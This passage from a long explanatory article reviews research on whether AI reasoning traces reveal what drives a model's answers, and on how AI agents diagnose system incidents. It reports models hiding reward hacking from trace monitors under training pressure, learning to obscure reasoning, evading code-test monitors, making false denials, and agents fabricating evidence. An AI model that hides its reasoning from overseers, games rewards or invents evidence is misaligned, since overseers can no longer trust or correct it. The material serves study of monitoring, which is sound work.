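Their own detector, SIFT, reads a model's activations, and they trained it to ignore such changes. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.75 to between 0.65 and 0.71. Paraphrasing changed only 8% of its verdicts, but it gave no verdict on 51% of traces. The average of four copies of a simpler detector, each trained from a different random start, scored almost as well as SIFT on the researchers' combined measure of stability and sensitivity.

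There are two reasons to be cautious about the exact figures. Mohammad and colleagues attribute over 80% of the detectors' instability to randomness in training, but in their own results this is true of only one of the six detectors, and the share for the others is about 30%. They also report SIFT's scores on Claude 3 and GPT-4o, even though outsiders cannot read those models' activations. The overall drop is still believable, since detectors of many kinds do worse on unfamiliar data. An operator should assume it applies to incident traces until someone has tested a detector on them.

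### Finding the step that mattered

A reader might try to identify only the step that led to the answer, rather than judge the whole trace. In the checkout trace, the comparison of timestamps looks like that step. Du and colleagues, whose resampling experiment measured each step's effect, also tested whether judge models could identify the steps that had affected the answer.

Such steps made up about 1.8% of all steps in the solutions by Qwen3-1.7B without its reasoning mode. The researchers scored each judge on how well it ranked these steps above the rest. Because their own estimates contain noise, even a perfect judge would not get a perfect score, so they calculated a realistic ceiling. The best untrained judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored about a ninth of that ceiling. Models trained for the task reached about half the ceiling on solutions with wrong answers, but only 10% to 20% of it on solutions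 with correct answers.

This is the reverse of the audit's result, where the judge did better on correct answers, but the two tasks are different. Du and colleagues suggest that in wrong solutions, the step that shifts the answer is often the one that states it, which makes it easy to spot. Their measure also differs from the everyday meaning of "important". A necessary calculation has no measured effect if the model would almost certainly have done it anyway, so a judge that labels it important is marked down for a reasonable reading.

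Some traces contain no step that shifts the model's answer. In a further test on 100 moral dilemmas, Qwen3-1.7B, this time in reasoning mode, wrote at least one such step in 58% of traces. When the prompt included a cue towards one answer, that fell to 15%, and even sentences that mentioned the cue usually had no measurable effect on the answer.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested people on a related task in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They showed 80 participants part of a trace for a school maths problem, with four earlier sentences marked, and asked which of them, if removed, would change what the model wrote at a given point. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50% over the 50 questions. On the 25 questions where at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was right only 40% of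 the time. Participants scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 21% on Qwen3's.

This test measures whether people can predict the model's next sentence. In one question, the model wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the sentence that had influenced it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". Without that remark, the model would have started planning what to find first. The participants failed at this kind of prediction, but they may still have known which facts the model's final answer depended on. The study did not test that, although it is what an engineer wants to know.

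### Do readers catch mistakes?

Readers do better at finding flaws in the reasoning itself. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave each of 800 people one trace that judged whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. Some of the traces had a planted flaw. Participants reported an error in 69% of traces with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in 39% of those that left out a key premise or step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of traces without a planted flaw, so some of that 39% was probably guesswork. Confident wording made people less likely to report a flaw. Models given the same task also missed omissions more often than other errors.

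An influence that the trace doesn't mention, such as a ticket title, is also an omission, and it should be at least as hard to notice as the ones in this study, where readers had the picture and text in front of them. The engineer can reread the title, but she may never see the old chat message that a tool returned.

Errors that remain after step-by-step reasoning may also be harder to detect automatically. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, found that asking models to reason step by step reduced hallucinations (false or irrelevant content) but weakened the signals that automated methods use to detect them. They tested only automated methods, so this doesn't show that people are misled in the same way.

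### Does seeing the trace make people rely on the model too much?

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on people. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight hard science and maths problems each, with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong. Participants earned a bonus for judging correctly whether each answer was right. Each of five groups of 25 saw something different:

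| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, participants who saw the raw trace accepted more correct answers and no more wrong ones, and their overall accuracy rose from 53.8% to 60.4%. These figures for raw traces don't support the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right. With arguments on both sides, accuracy was the same and participants accepted the fewest wrong answers. But each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, and the main results include no significance tests, so the 7-point drop in wrong answers accepted could easily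 be chance.

Participants' opinion of the raw trace mattered more than whether they saw one. When they said it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted 87% of answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Feeling that they understood the model was therefore a poor guide to whether its answer was right. Some participants may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

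A larger experiment gives clearer evidence of unwarranted reliance. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people predict which job candidates a company would hire. Participants made their own choice, saw a Gemini model's recommendation and then made a final choice. In the second half, they also had a rating of each candidate's personality, which they knew the model didn't have.

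In the first half of the study, participants had no information that the model lacked. Seeing the model's reasoning made them slightly more likely to agree with it and improved their accuracy modestly, because the model was usually the better judge. In the second half, participants also had information that the model lacked. Those who saw no reasoning agreed with the model 77.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% for those who saw a short version of its reasoning and 81.7% for those who saw a long one. The extra information improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without the reasoning, 16.2 with the short version and 15.0 with the long one.

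These effects are small and the participants were not experts, but the experiment resembles a familiar situation at the shop. The engineer may know that a colleague started a large reporting job at two o'clock, a fact missing from the model's telemetry data. The experiment suggests that reading the model's reasoning would still make her slightly more likely to accept its diagnosis. Writing down her own suspicion first may not prevent this, since participants also committed to a choice before they saw the model's.

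### Who decides which traces are unfaithful?

The FaithCoT-Bench experts judged each trace from its text, and a judge model reads the same text. Agreement between them shows that they share an idea of what an unfaithful trace looks like. If an influence leaves no sign in the trace, both may call the trace faithful, and the judge's mistake is then scored as correct. Angdembay and colleagues add that the experts could plausibly see whether each answer was correct, which may have made them harsher on traces with wrong answers. That would exaggerate how well wrong answers predict unfaithfulness.

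Even in a hint test, where the experimenter knows what the cue was, someone has to decide whether the trace acknowledges it. For one model, Young's strictest and most lenient methods differed by 30.6 percentage points on the same traces. *Lie to Me* has no large hand-labelled set to show which method is right, because labelling thousands of traces would have cost too much. The stricter judge also received at most 8,000 characters of each trace. Longer traces had the middle cut out, so the judge would have missed any acknowledgement that appeared only there.

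Angdembay and colleagues created unfaithful traces on purpose by telling seven models to justify an answer they had been given, then compared the results with genuine solutions. Probes could distinguish the two in every model. But when the researchers tried these probes on the expert-labelled traces in two of the models, the probes did not reliably beat chance. A detector trained this way may learn to recognise a model following an instruction to rationalise, and there is no such instruction when a ticket title sways a diagnosis.

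Probes trained on traces where a hint had changed the answer did somewhat better, at least for Llama. But the labels on those traces contain errors too. When the researchers reran the same problems without the hint, the models got 59% of them right, so in many cases the hint may not have changed the answer.

A log can confirm or refute a model's claims about its actions without anyone's judgement. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told models to follow a procedure, such as opening files one at a time, and checked their tool calls. Nine people who read only the models' text identified none of the 15 sessions in which the model had followed the procedure. The sample is small, and a log of actions doesn't record why a model chose its answer.

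The shop could make better labels for testing its own judge model. The engineer could run the diagnostic model twenty times on each of a set of past tickets, ten with a neutral title and ten with a title that names the database. Suppose that, on one ticket, the model diagnoses a database fault in two of the neutral runs and nine of the others. The title must have swayed most of those nine diagnoses, so any of their traces that don't mention it probably omit an influence. She could give these traces to the judge and count how many it flags, and how many false alarms it raises on tickets where the title made no difference. The result would hold only for titles, because she can label only the influences she has varied.

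## Are newer models' traces becoming more or less informative?

The engineer's labelled traces would all come from one version of one model, which the developer may replace within months. Training shapes the trace as well as the answer, so the next version's traces may leave out more or less than this one's.

### What the training score leaves out

When developers score only final answers, reinforcement learning adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ to raise the average score $R$ of its answers $a$ to a problem $x$:

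$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(z,a)\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(x,a)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model and $z$ is its trace. The score does not depend on $z$, but training still changes the trace because it makes every token in a successful run more likely. Suppose a developer trains a model on old tickets with known causes. In one run, the model compares the timestamps and concludes that the database is at fault. In another, it takes the same answer from the title and writes out the comparison without using it. Both answers are right, so training reinforces both runs equally. Traces become more accurate only as far as accuracy helps the model find the right answer. That may be why, in Chen and colleagues' experiment at Anthropic, more training of this kind at first made a model mention more of the cues it used, but then stopped helping.

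In the position paper *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) object to scoring each response on its own. Detecting that a ticket's title swayed a diagnosis, for example, takes at least two diagnoses made under different titles. The researchers propose training on groups of related inputs, and treat a faithful trace as a form of consistency between a model's description of its behaviour and the behaviour itself.

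The alternative is to score the trace too, such as by penalising any mention of cheating. A model can then improve its score by cheating less or by mentioning it less. Google tested for this effect in a small training run, separate from its production models, that put pressure on the trace. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by a relative 26%, while words associated with hacking fell by 61%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Anyone judging the run by its traces would have thought cheating was declining. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without that pressure, so the pressure probably caused the drop in mentions.

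Developers can also make traces less informative even if they don't score them. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which models learned to obscure their reasoning, even on unfamiliar tasks, when only their outputs were supervised. Training a model to write shorter traces saves money but can remove steps that a reader needs.

OpenAI's policy is not to directly optimise the traces of its leading reasoning models, but it has disclosed that it accidentally graded traces in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

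### Two proxies for monitorability

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Jeffrey Wang, Jakub Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) examines how each stage of development affects two proxies for monitorability: how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, and how far it can shape its trace on request, called controllability.

Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, affects the first proxy. Developers track it with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts $N$ tokens of text:

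$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight, for example, would have a perplexity of 8. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without a trace. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects further evidence of a strong correlation. Pretraining aims to lower perplexity, so ordinary progress increases the number of problems a model can solve without writing out steps.

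Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. The LessWrong post mentions reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that runs its activations through the same layers more than once before it produces a token. Looping adds sequential steps to a single pass, which weakens the argument that long calculations have to appear in the text.

Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues conclude that the proxies together indicate models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

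They also call the proxies imperfect, because both measure what a model is able to do, while monitorability depends on what it actually does. In Dhoot and colleagues' tests, for example, models tended to write out the decoding of complex cues even when they could have done it silently. A model that scores better without a trace could leave more of its reasoning unwritten, but it may still write that reasoning out.

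Controllability is also the less important of the two proxies in the checkout example. A model needs no special control over its trace to omit the ticket's title, because it can write about the errors in the log as it would for any other ticket. Low controllability therefore does little to prevent an ordinary omission. The engineer has more reason to worry about a model that diagnoses well without reasoning, because its answers are less likely to depend on what it writes.

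### Poor control in March, and later signs

Eight months earlier, results on controllability had been reassuring. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the trace, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. The leading models complied in between 0.1% and 15.4% of their traces. They often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, but continued to break it.

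Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both reduced it. One 7-billion-parameter OLMo model lost more than 90% of its controllability during training on mathematics. The November study found that reinforcement learning can also increase controllability, so the March result for OLMo does not hold generally. The effect may depend on what a developer trains the model to do.

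OpenAI acknowledged in March that following a user's instruction is only a stand-in for whether a model pursuing a bad aim could hide that aim. The test also covers a narrow set of instructions, and models control some features of their traces better than others. Results also vary by developer. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control over its traces than any later model, but nobody knew this at its release because the test did not yet exist.

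Astra provided more direct evidence. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that safety researchers thought the model did less of its reasoning in visible text, and in OpenAI's own tests it was less monitorable than earlier models. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute concluded in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

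Traces probably became more informative when reasoning models arrived, and the newest models have probably started to lose some of that gain. The first reasoning models mentioned cues far more often than the prompted models before them, as Chua and Evans found with DeepSeek-R1. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that longer traces are typically easier to monitor, and reasoning models write long ones.

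### Training a model to depend on its steps

If training can make traces worse, it might also make them better. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, turned a step-editing test into a training method. They replace step $i$ of a trace $r$ with an irrelevant fact from a similar subject, let the model write the rest again to produce a new trace $r^{(i)}$, and measure how far the probability of the original answer $a$ to question $q$ has dropped:

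$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q, r^{(i)})$$

A score of 0.7 means the answer has become about half as likely. The researchers kept altered traces that scored between 0.5 and 8. They then trained three small models on the text after the replaced step, giving more weight to traces with higher scores.

All three models then scored higher on three sets of questions. The largest relative gain, 1,722%, was on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that combine several facts. The change in probability sounds less dramatic. For Qwen3-4B, replacing a step made the original answer about 3% less likely before training and about 44% less likely afterwards. The models also depended more on their traces in two tests not used in training. One cut the trace short, and the other replaced one step but kept the later ones.

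Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, but Mistral 7B's accuracy on school arithmetic problems fell from 50% to 41%, and the error margins do not overlap. They also compared LIFT with models they had trained on final answers alone. Such training could weaken a model's dependence on its trace, so part of LIFT's measured gain may reflect that weakening.

The choice of training examples is a bigger concern. The researchers left out traces that scored below 0.5, which were typically those in which the model ignored the irrelevant fact or corrected itself. The model therefore learned from cases where a bad step had misled it, and rarely from cases where it had recovered. Given a wrong timestamp, a model trained this way might base its whole diagnosis on the mistake. It would score well for faithfulness but be a worse investigator than a model that checked the log again.

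The researchers also appended the correct answer to the higher-scoring examples, whatever the reasoning before it had concluded. Some of these examples may therefore train the model to give a correct answer after derailed reasoning, the kind of mismatch that LIFT should remove.

### Training traces to predict the output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues reward a trace for how much it reveals about the output that follows, beyond what the prompt already reveals. This quantity is the conditional mutual information between trace and output. To estimate it, they sample $n$ traces $z$ and outputs $o$ for the same prompt $x$, and compare how likely each output is after its own trace with how likely it is on average after all $n$:

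$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\,\log\frac{\pi(o_i \mid x, z_i)}{\bar{p}_i}$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the output's length in tokens, and $\bar{p}_i$ is its average probability over the $n$ traces. Suppose the model investigates one ticket four times and gives one-token answers. Two traces make "database" 90% likely and the other two make it 10% likely, so the average is 50%. If one of the first two traces leads to "database", it scores $\log(0.9/0.5)$, or about 0.59. If all four traces had made "database" 90% likely, each would have scored zero.

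The method concentrates on the least informative traces, so a model cannot score well by improving only the ones that were already good. It also penalises changes in the output that follows a given trace, because the model could otherwise raise its score by giving words meanings that no reader shares. The training uses no labels and no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

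The researchers first tried this on three models that earlier training had made less monitorable:

| Earlier training | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded shorter traces | GPT-OSS-120B | A judge model rated the traces 3.48 out of 4, down from 3.79 | About 3.66, with 80% of the saving in tokens kept |
| Rewarded passing visible code tests while evading a monitor | Qwen2.5-7B | A monitor caught 1.4% of cheating solutions | 37.4% |
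| Used documents about concealing product defects and being monitored | GPT-OSS-120B | A monitor caught 39.5% of false denials | 93.1% |

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose traces nobody had deliberately damaged. Two monitors then predicted from part of a trace whether the response would be safe. Their balanced accuracy rose by 3 to 11 percentage points across three benchmarks.

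One drawback is that traces get longer. On moral dilemmas containing a cue, GPT-OSS-20B's traces grew from an average of 35 sentences to 78. By Du and colleagues' method, the share of traces with at least one passage that shifted the answer rose from 24% to 32%, but the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. Such passages also made up a smaller part of each trace, so a reader would have to search through more text to find them.

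The training also changed behaviour. The Qwen model's cheating fell from 86% of solutions to 27%, while its share of correct solutions rose from 11% to 49%. Most of the rise in correct solutions came from the model writing different traces, of a kind that already led to correct code before the training. This is good for a coding assistant, but someone who wanted to know why the original model cheated would mostly be reading good explanations of the trained model's honest solutions.

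### Is a better score a more faithful trace?

A trace can receive the full mutual-information reward without explaining anything. If its first line is "The database is at fault" and the answer always agrees, the trace predicts the answer perfectly, whatever led the model to write that line. The reward also measures only how much the trace helps predict the answer beyond what the prompt already reveals. If a title in the prompt leads the model to the same diagnosis in every run, no trace is rewarded for predicting that diagnosis, whether or not it mentions the title. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and describe monitorability as weaker than complete faithfulness.

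LIFT comes closer to measuring causation because it tests whether the steps affect the answer, but it does not test what produced the steps. In the cosine example from Lindsey and colleagues, training the model to make its answer depend more on its steps would not have made it mention the user's suggestion.

A third approach trains models to report such influences directly. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) paired ordinary prompts with versions that had an added cue, fact or pressure, and trained models to describe what part the addition played. They found that monitorability scores generally rose with all three training methods they tried, but also showed why a higher score can mislead.

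Suppose the model blames the database in a share $p_1$ of runs when the title names it, and in a share $p_0$ when the title is neutral. The title then caused at least a fraction $c = (p_1 - p_0)/p_1$ of the database diagnoses made under it. If a monitor detects the title's influence in a fraction $d$ of those diagnoses, Fu and colleagues prove that its detection rate on the ones the title really caused, $r_c$, lies between two limits:

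$$\max\left\{0, \frac{d + c - 1}{c}\right\} \le r_c \le \min\left\{1, \frac{d}{c}\right\}$$

The upper limit is the usual score, which Guan and colleagues introduced as a measure of sensitivity. With $p_1 = 0.8$, $p_0 = 0.2$ and $d = 0.6$, the true rate is between 47% and 80%. If the model blames the database in 40% of neutral runs after training, and nothing else changes, the limits become 20% and 100%. The usual score therefore rises from 80% to 100%, although the monitor detects the influence as often as before.

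This happened on a smaller scale in the experiments. After one kind of training, Qwen3.5-4B's score on a set of logic questions with cues rose by 12.45 points when Fu and colleagues used the upper limit and fell by 6.22 when they used the lower limit. They state that a rise in these scores does not by itself show better detection of what the added text caused.

Training on one measure and testing on another would give more convincing evidence. Researchers could run a hint test on a model trained with LIFT or the mutual-information reward, using kinds of cues that were not in its training. If the model acknowledged more of the cues that swayed it, with no rise in false reports of influence, its traces would have become more faithful on those cues.

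Even that result would apply only to the model and settings that produced it. Changing a model's reasoning effort can make its trace longer or shorter, and in OpenAI's March study, this change alone altered how well the model controlled the text of its trace. If the provider upgrades the model, the engineer's record of how often it mentioned ticket titles describes a system she no longer uses. She should store the model version, effort level, prompt and tools with every test result. Whenever one of these changes, she should rerun a small set of tickets with swapped titles.

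## What goes wrong in the reasoning of models that diagnose incidents?

Most of the tests described so far used exam questions, puzzles or short agent tasks. Other researchers have studied models that diagnose failures in cloud systems and may run dozens of queries before answering. These studies mainly examined whether the models investigated well, so their results need careful interpretation as evidence about faithfulness.

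### How a diagnostic agent works

An investigation usually starts with alerts, which monitoring software raises when a measurement leaves its normal range. The alerts go into a prompt with a description of the system, a list of tools and instructions for the answer. The model then works in a loop, where it writes a thought about what to check, takes an action by calling a tool, and reads the tool's output, called the observation. Each observation is added to the prompt for the next step. The loop ends when the model names a cause or runs out of steps. This pattern is called ReAct, for reasoning and acting.

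At the shop, the alert is about the checkout's response time. The model might first look up the services the checkout calls, which include the payment service. It might then examine a slow request, find the eight-second wait at the payment database, and fetch the database's log. Each result narrows the search, provided the model interprets it correctly and acts on it.

Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, described one investigation in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a March 2026 talk at QCon London. On New Year's Eve, requests to Claude Opus 4.5 began to fail, and Palcuie asked Claude to investigate. Claude queried the last hour of errors and found a fault in the code that processes images. It then read some of the failing requests and saw that each contained exactly 22 images. Further queries showed that about 200 accounts were sending such requests, and that someone had opened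 roughly 4,000 similar accounts in the same period. Claude concluded that this was fraud, whereas Palcuie would have stopped after reporting a software bug.

Palcuie also said that Claude repeatedly mistook a cache failure for a rise in demand. Anthropic's servers cache intermediate results so that they don't have to process a whole prompt again for each new token. When the cache fails, the servers have to redo that work, and the graphs show requests roughly doubling just as errors appear. Claude would recommend adding servers, and Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. A note in the model's standing instructions fixed this case, but Claude still confused correlation with causation in others.

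This is one engineer's experience, but other teams at the company rely on similar agents. Anthropic's *Claude on call*, for example, describes an agent that responds first when automated software tests fail. Asked why 44 tests had stopped running, the agent found they had disappeared when someone turned on a new feature that morning.

### Sixteen kinds of failure

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Evelien Riddell, James Riddell and colleagues (2026) catalogued the mistakes models make in such investigations. To study reasoning separately from other skills, such as writing code to search gigabytes of logs, they simplified the task. They took 300 recorded faults from two demonstration systems, MicroSS, which has 24 components, and Online Boutique, a mock online shop with 60. Software turned the telemetry into alerts, and the researchers mapped which components call, contain or run on which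 others. Each run had a single fault. The model had to give three ranked hypotheses, each with a component, a fault type, a propagation path and a written justification.

Riddell and colleagues ran the six open-weight models, which had between 3 billion and 104 billion parameters, in up to three workflows. One was the ReAct loop. In Plan-and-Execute, the model wrote a plan, carried it out step by step and revised it as it went. In Straight-Shot, the model received all the alerts and the whole map at once and answered without tools. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 ran only in Straight-Shot because it could not call tools. The 48,000 runs took 228 days of computing time.

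The researchers built their list of 16 failures by studying 170 outputs. GPT-5 then acted as the judge model and looked for these failures in 3,073 trajectories. Four of them would look like this at the checkout:

| Failure | What happens at the checkout |
|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | The model cites a full disk on the payment database, but no alert, log or metric records one. |
| Confused provenance | The checkout's log contains the message "payment service did not respond". The model blames the checkout because the message appeared there. |
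| Temporal misordering | The database began a backup at 14:10. The model blames the backup for connection errors that began at 14:03. |
| Anchoring | The model suspects the database after the first alert. It plans to check the cache and the network too, but never does. |

The engineer could find the first three by comparing the diagnosis with the telemetry, because each one leaves a false or unsupported statement in the text. Anchoring is harder to find because every statement in an anchored diagnosis may be true. She would have to read the whole trajectory and notice what the model had not checked.

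Some failures were visible in the trajectory. A model might write that it could not call a tool, assume what the tool would have returned, and later treat that assumption as fact. Qwen 3 4B, the second-smallest model, used tools to explore the map in only 23.4% of its ReAct runs. In the other runs it had to guess how the fault had spread, and its first hypothesis almost never contained a path that existed on the map.

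The models averaged 5.1 failures per trajectory in the ReAct workflow, 4.8 in Plan-and-Execute and 4.6 in Straight-Shot. The most frequent group was unsupported claims about individual hypotheses, such as fabricated evidence and events placed in the wrong order.

### Which failures go with wrong answers?

Riddell and colleagues counted a hypothesis as correct only if it named both the right component and the right type of fault. The best model, Qwen 3 32B, put a correct hypothesis first in at most 31% of runs on MicroSS and 3.5% on Online Boutique. When the correct hypothesis could be any of its three, the figures were 36% and 8.8%. Random guesses would have scored 6% and 0.4%.

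Letting the models investigate with tools rarely made them more accurate than they were with Straight-Shot, which gave them no tools. It did help Llama 3.3 70B describe propagation paths that existed on the MicroSS map, though the fault had not necessarily followed those paths. At least one such path appeared among the model's three hypotheses in 61% of runs without tools and 78% of runs with Plan-and-Execute.

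To see which failures predict wrong answers, the researchers compared the share of correct runs with a given failure, $p_1$, to the share without it, $p_0$:

$$\mathrm{RD} = p_1 - p_0 \qquad \mathrm{RR} = \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

Four failures stood out: anchoring, repetition without progress, arbitrary choice of evidence, and failure to revise a belief after contrary evidence. For each failure, the share of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower in runs with it than in runs without it (the risk difference, or RD), and a correct answer was at least 45% less likely (a relative risk, or RR, of at most 0.55). For example, if 15% of anchored runs and 35% of the others were correct, RD would be −20 percentage points and RR would be 0.43.

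Two other failures, confused provenance and insufficient evidence, seemed to go with correct answers because every run had to contain three hypotheses. Suppose the model correctly names the payment database and is sure of it. It still has to give two more hypotheses, so it adds the checkout based on an error message. The run then counts as both correct and a case of confused provenance, although the mistake did not help the model find the answer.

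GPT-5's labels are open to some doubt. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of the labelled trajectories, and the paper reports a very high Cohen's kappa of 0.92. It doesn't make clear whether this measures their agreement with each other or with GPT-5, and 30 trajectories contain few examples of the rarer failures. GPT-5's prompt also included the true root cause. Although the prompt included an instruction not to mark a failure merely because the answer was wrong, knowing the answer may still have made GPT-5 more likely to mark failures in wrong diagnoses. That would exaggerate how well the failures predict errors, a problem that may also affect the expert labels in FaithCoT-Bench.

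The models are also old and small by current standards. Llama 3.2, Llama 3.3 and Command R+ date from 2024, and the other three from 2025. Riddell and colleagues chose open-weight models because companies may want to keep telemetry on their own machines. In a different test, reported in *From Structured Graphs to Unstructured Evidence* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B gave a fully correct diagnosis in 68% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 97%. The accuracy figures from *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* are therefore a poor guide to what a current model would achieve. Its list of failures is more likely to stay useful, and later work on stronger models found many of the same failures.

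### The right service by the wrong route

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, asked whether agents that find the root cause also understand how the fault spread. They ran ten combinations of model and agent framework (the software that sets an agent's prompts, tools and order of work) on 500 failures of Train Ticket, a demonstration microservice system, producing 5,000 trajectories. Nine frameworks ran with Qwen3.5-Plus, and one of them, ThinkDepth.ai, also ran with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

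For each failure, the researchers worked out the true propagation path or paths from the fault they knew about, the telemetry and a map of which services call which. At the end of each run, the agent had to name a root-cause service and list the services and links through which it thought the fault had spread. If $V^*$ and $E^*$ are the true sets of affected services and links, and $V$ and $E$ are the agent's, then

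$$\text{Node F1} = \frac{2|V \cap V^*|}{|V| + |V^*|} \qquad \text{Edge F1} = \frac{2|E \cap E^*|}{|E| + |E^*|}$$

Both scores run from 0 to 1 and fall when the agent leaves out a real item or adds a false one. Suppose a fault starts in the database, spreads to the payment service, and spreads from there to the checkout. An agent that lists all three services and correctly names the database as the root cause, but links the database directly to each of the other two, has a Node F1 of 1 and an Edge F1 of 0.5.

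These are some of the results, with F1 scores only for runs that named the correct root cause:

| Framework and model | Correct root cause | Node F1 | Edge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mABC, Qwen3.5-Plus | 42.6% | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| TaskWeaver, Qwen3.5-Plus | 65.2% | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-Plus | 79.6% | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Qwen3.5-Plus | 79.2% | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0% | 0.82 | 0.67 |

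Changing the model in ThinkDepth.ai raised accuracy by 10.8 points, but the explanations given with correct answers hardly improved. Even when either model named the right service, its explanation was often partly wrong. Lu and colleagues point to a similar gap in OpenRCA 2.0, another set of diagnostic tests.

They conclude that links are harder to recover than services. That is plausible, but some of the difference comes from the scoring. If the agent leaves out the payment service and links the database directly to the checkout, its Node F1 is 0.8 but its Edge F1 is zero. One missing service can remove every correct link, so Edge F1 would usually be lower even if agents were no worse at recognising links than services.

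The agents' queries give clearer evidence of the problem. Lu and colleagues examined the 154 runs in which ThinkDepth.ai named the wrong root cause, 104 with Qwen and 50 with Sonnet. In 68% of the Qwen runs and 54% of the Sonnet runs, the agent claimed that a fault had passed from one service to another but hadn't checked the request traces for that link. In the shop example, the model would claim that the database had slowed the payment service without having looked at the traces of any slow payments.

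This was one of 12 failures, which the researchers sorted into three families. In omissions, the agent never looked for evidence that was available. For example, 52% of the failed Qwen runs and 26% of the failed Sonnet runs didn't compare the incident with a healthy period, so the agent could blame a database that always logs a few connection errors. In misreadings, the agent misunderstood the evidence it had. It might assume that a service is healthy because it logs nothing, when the service may have crashed. The third family, general reasoning, includes keeping an early hypothesis despite later evidence against it.

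The most common misreading was confusing the two sides of a call between services. For example, the payment service's records show an eight-second wait, and the agent blames the payment service instead of the database it was waiting for. This mistake occurred in 86% of Sonnet's failed runs and 62% of Qwen's. Sonnet failed less than half as often as Qwen, so these percentages correspond to 43 Sonnet runs and 64 Qwen runs out of the same 500 incidents. Lu and colleagues describe Sonnet as a model that fails mainly by misreading, but fewer of its runs than Qwen's failed with this mistake. Every other failure on the list also occurred in fewer of Sonnet's failed runs, except inventing a cause outside the permitted set, which occurred in 41 of Sonnet's failed runs and 21 of Qwen's.

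Sonnet also made better use of what it found. It followed up at least some of the relevant evidence from the previous result in 54.3% of its steps, compared with 24.9% for Qwen. The researchers measured this from the services named in the queries and results, so it doesn't depend on what either model wrote about its reasons. In ThinkDepth.ai, Qwen's accuracy fell from 85.5% when the symptom was two steps from the cause to 57.1% when it was five steps away, while Sonnet's stayed between 85.7% and 96.8%.

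### Can better instructions repair the reasoning?

Lu and colleagues used their list of failures to build DiagGuard, which adds two parts to an existing agent. Both parts work without access to the correct answer. The Grounder gives the agent a profile of the available data before its first query, so the agent is less likely to overlook a whole type of evidence. The Verifier supplies a list of checks at the start and, once the agent has drafted an answer, prompts it to reconcile that answer with the evidence it has collected.

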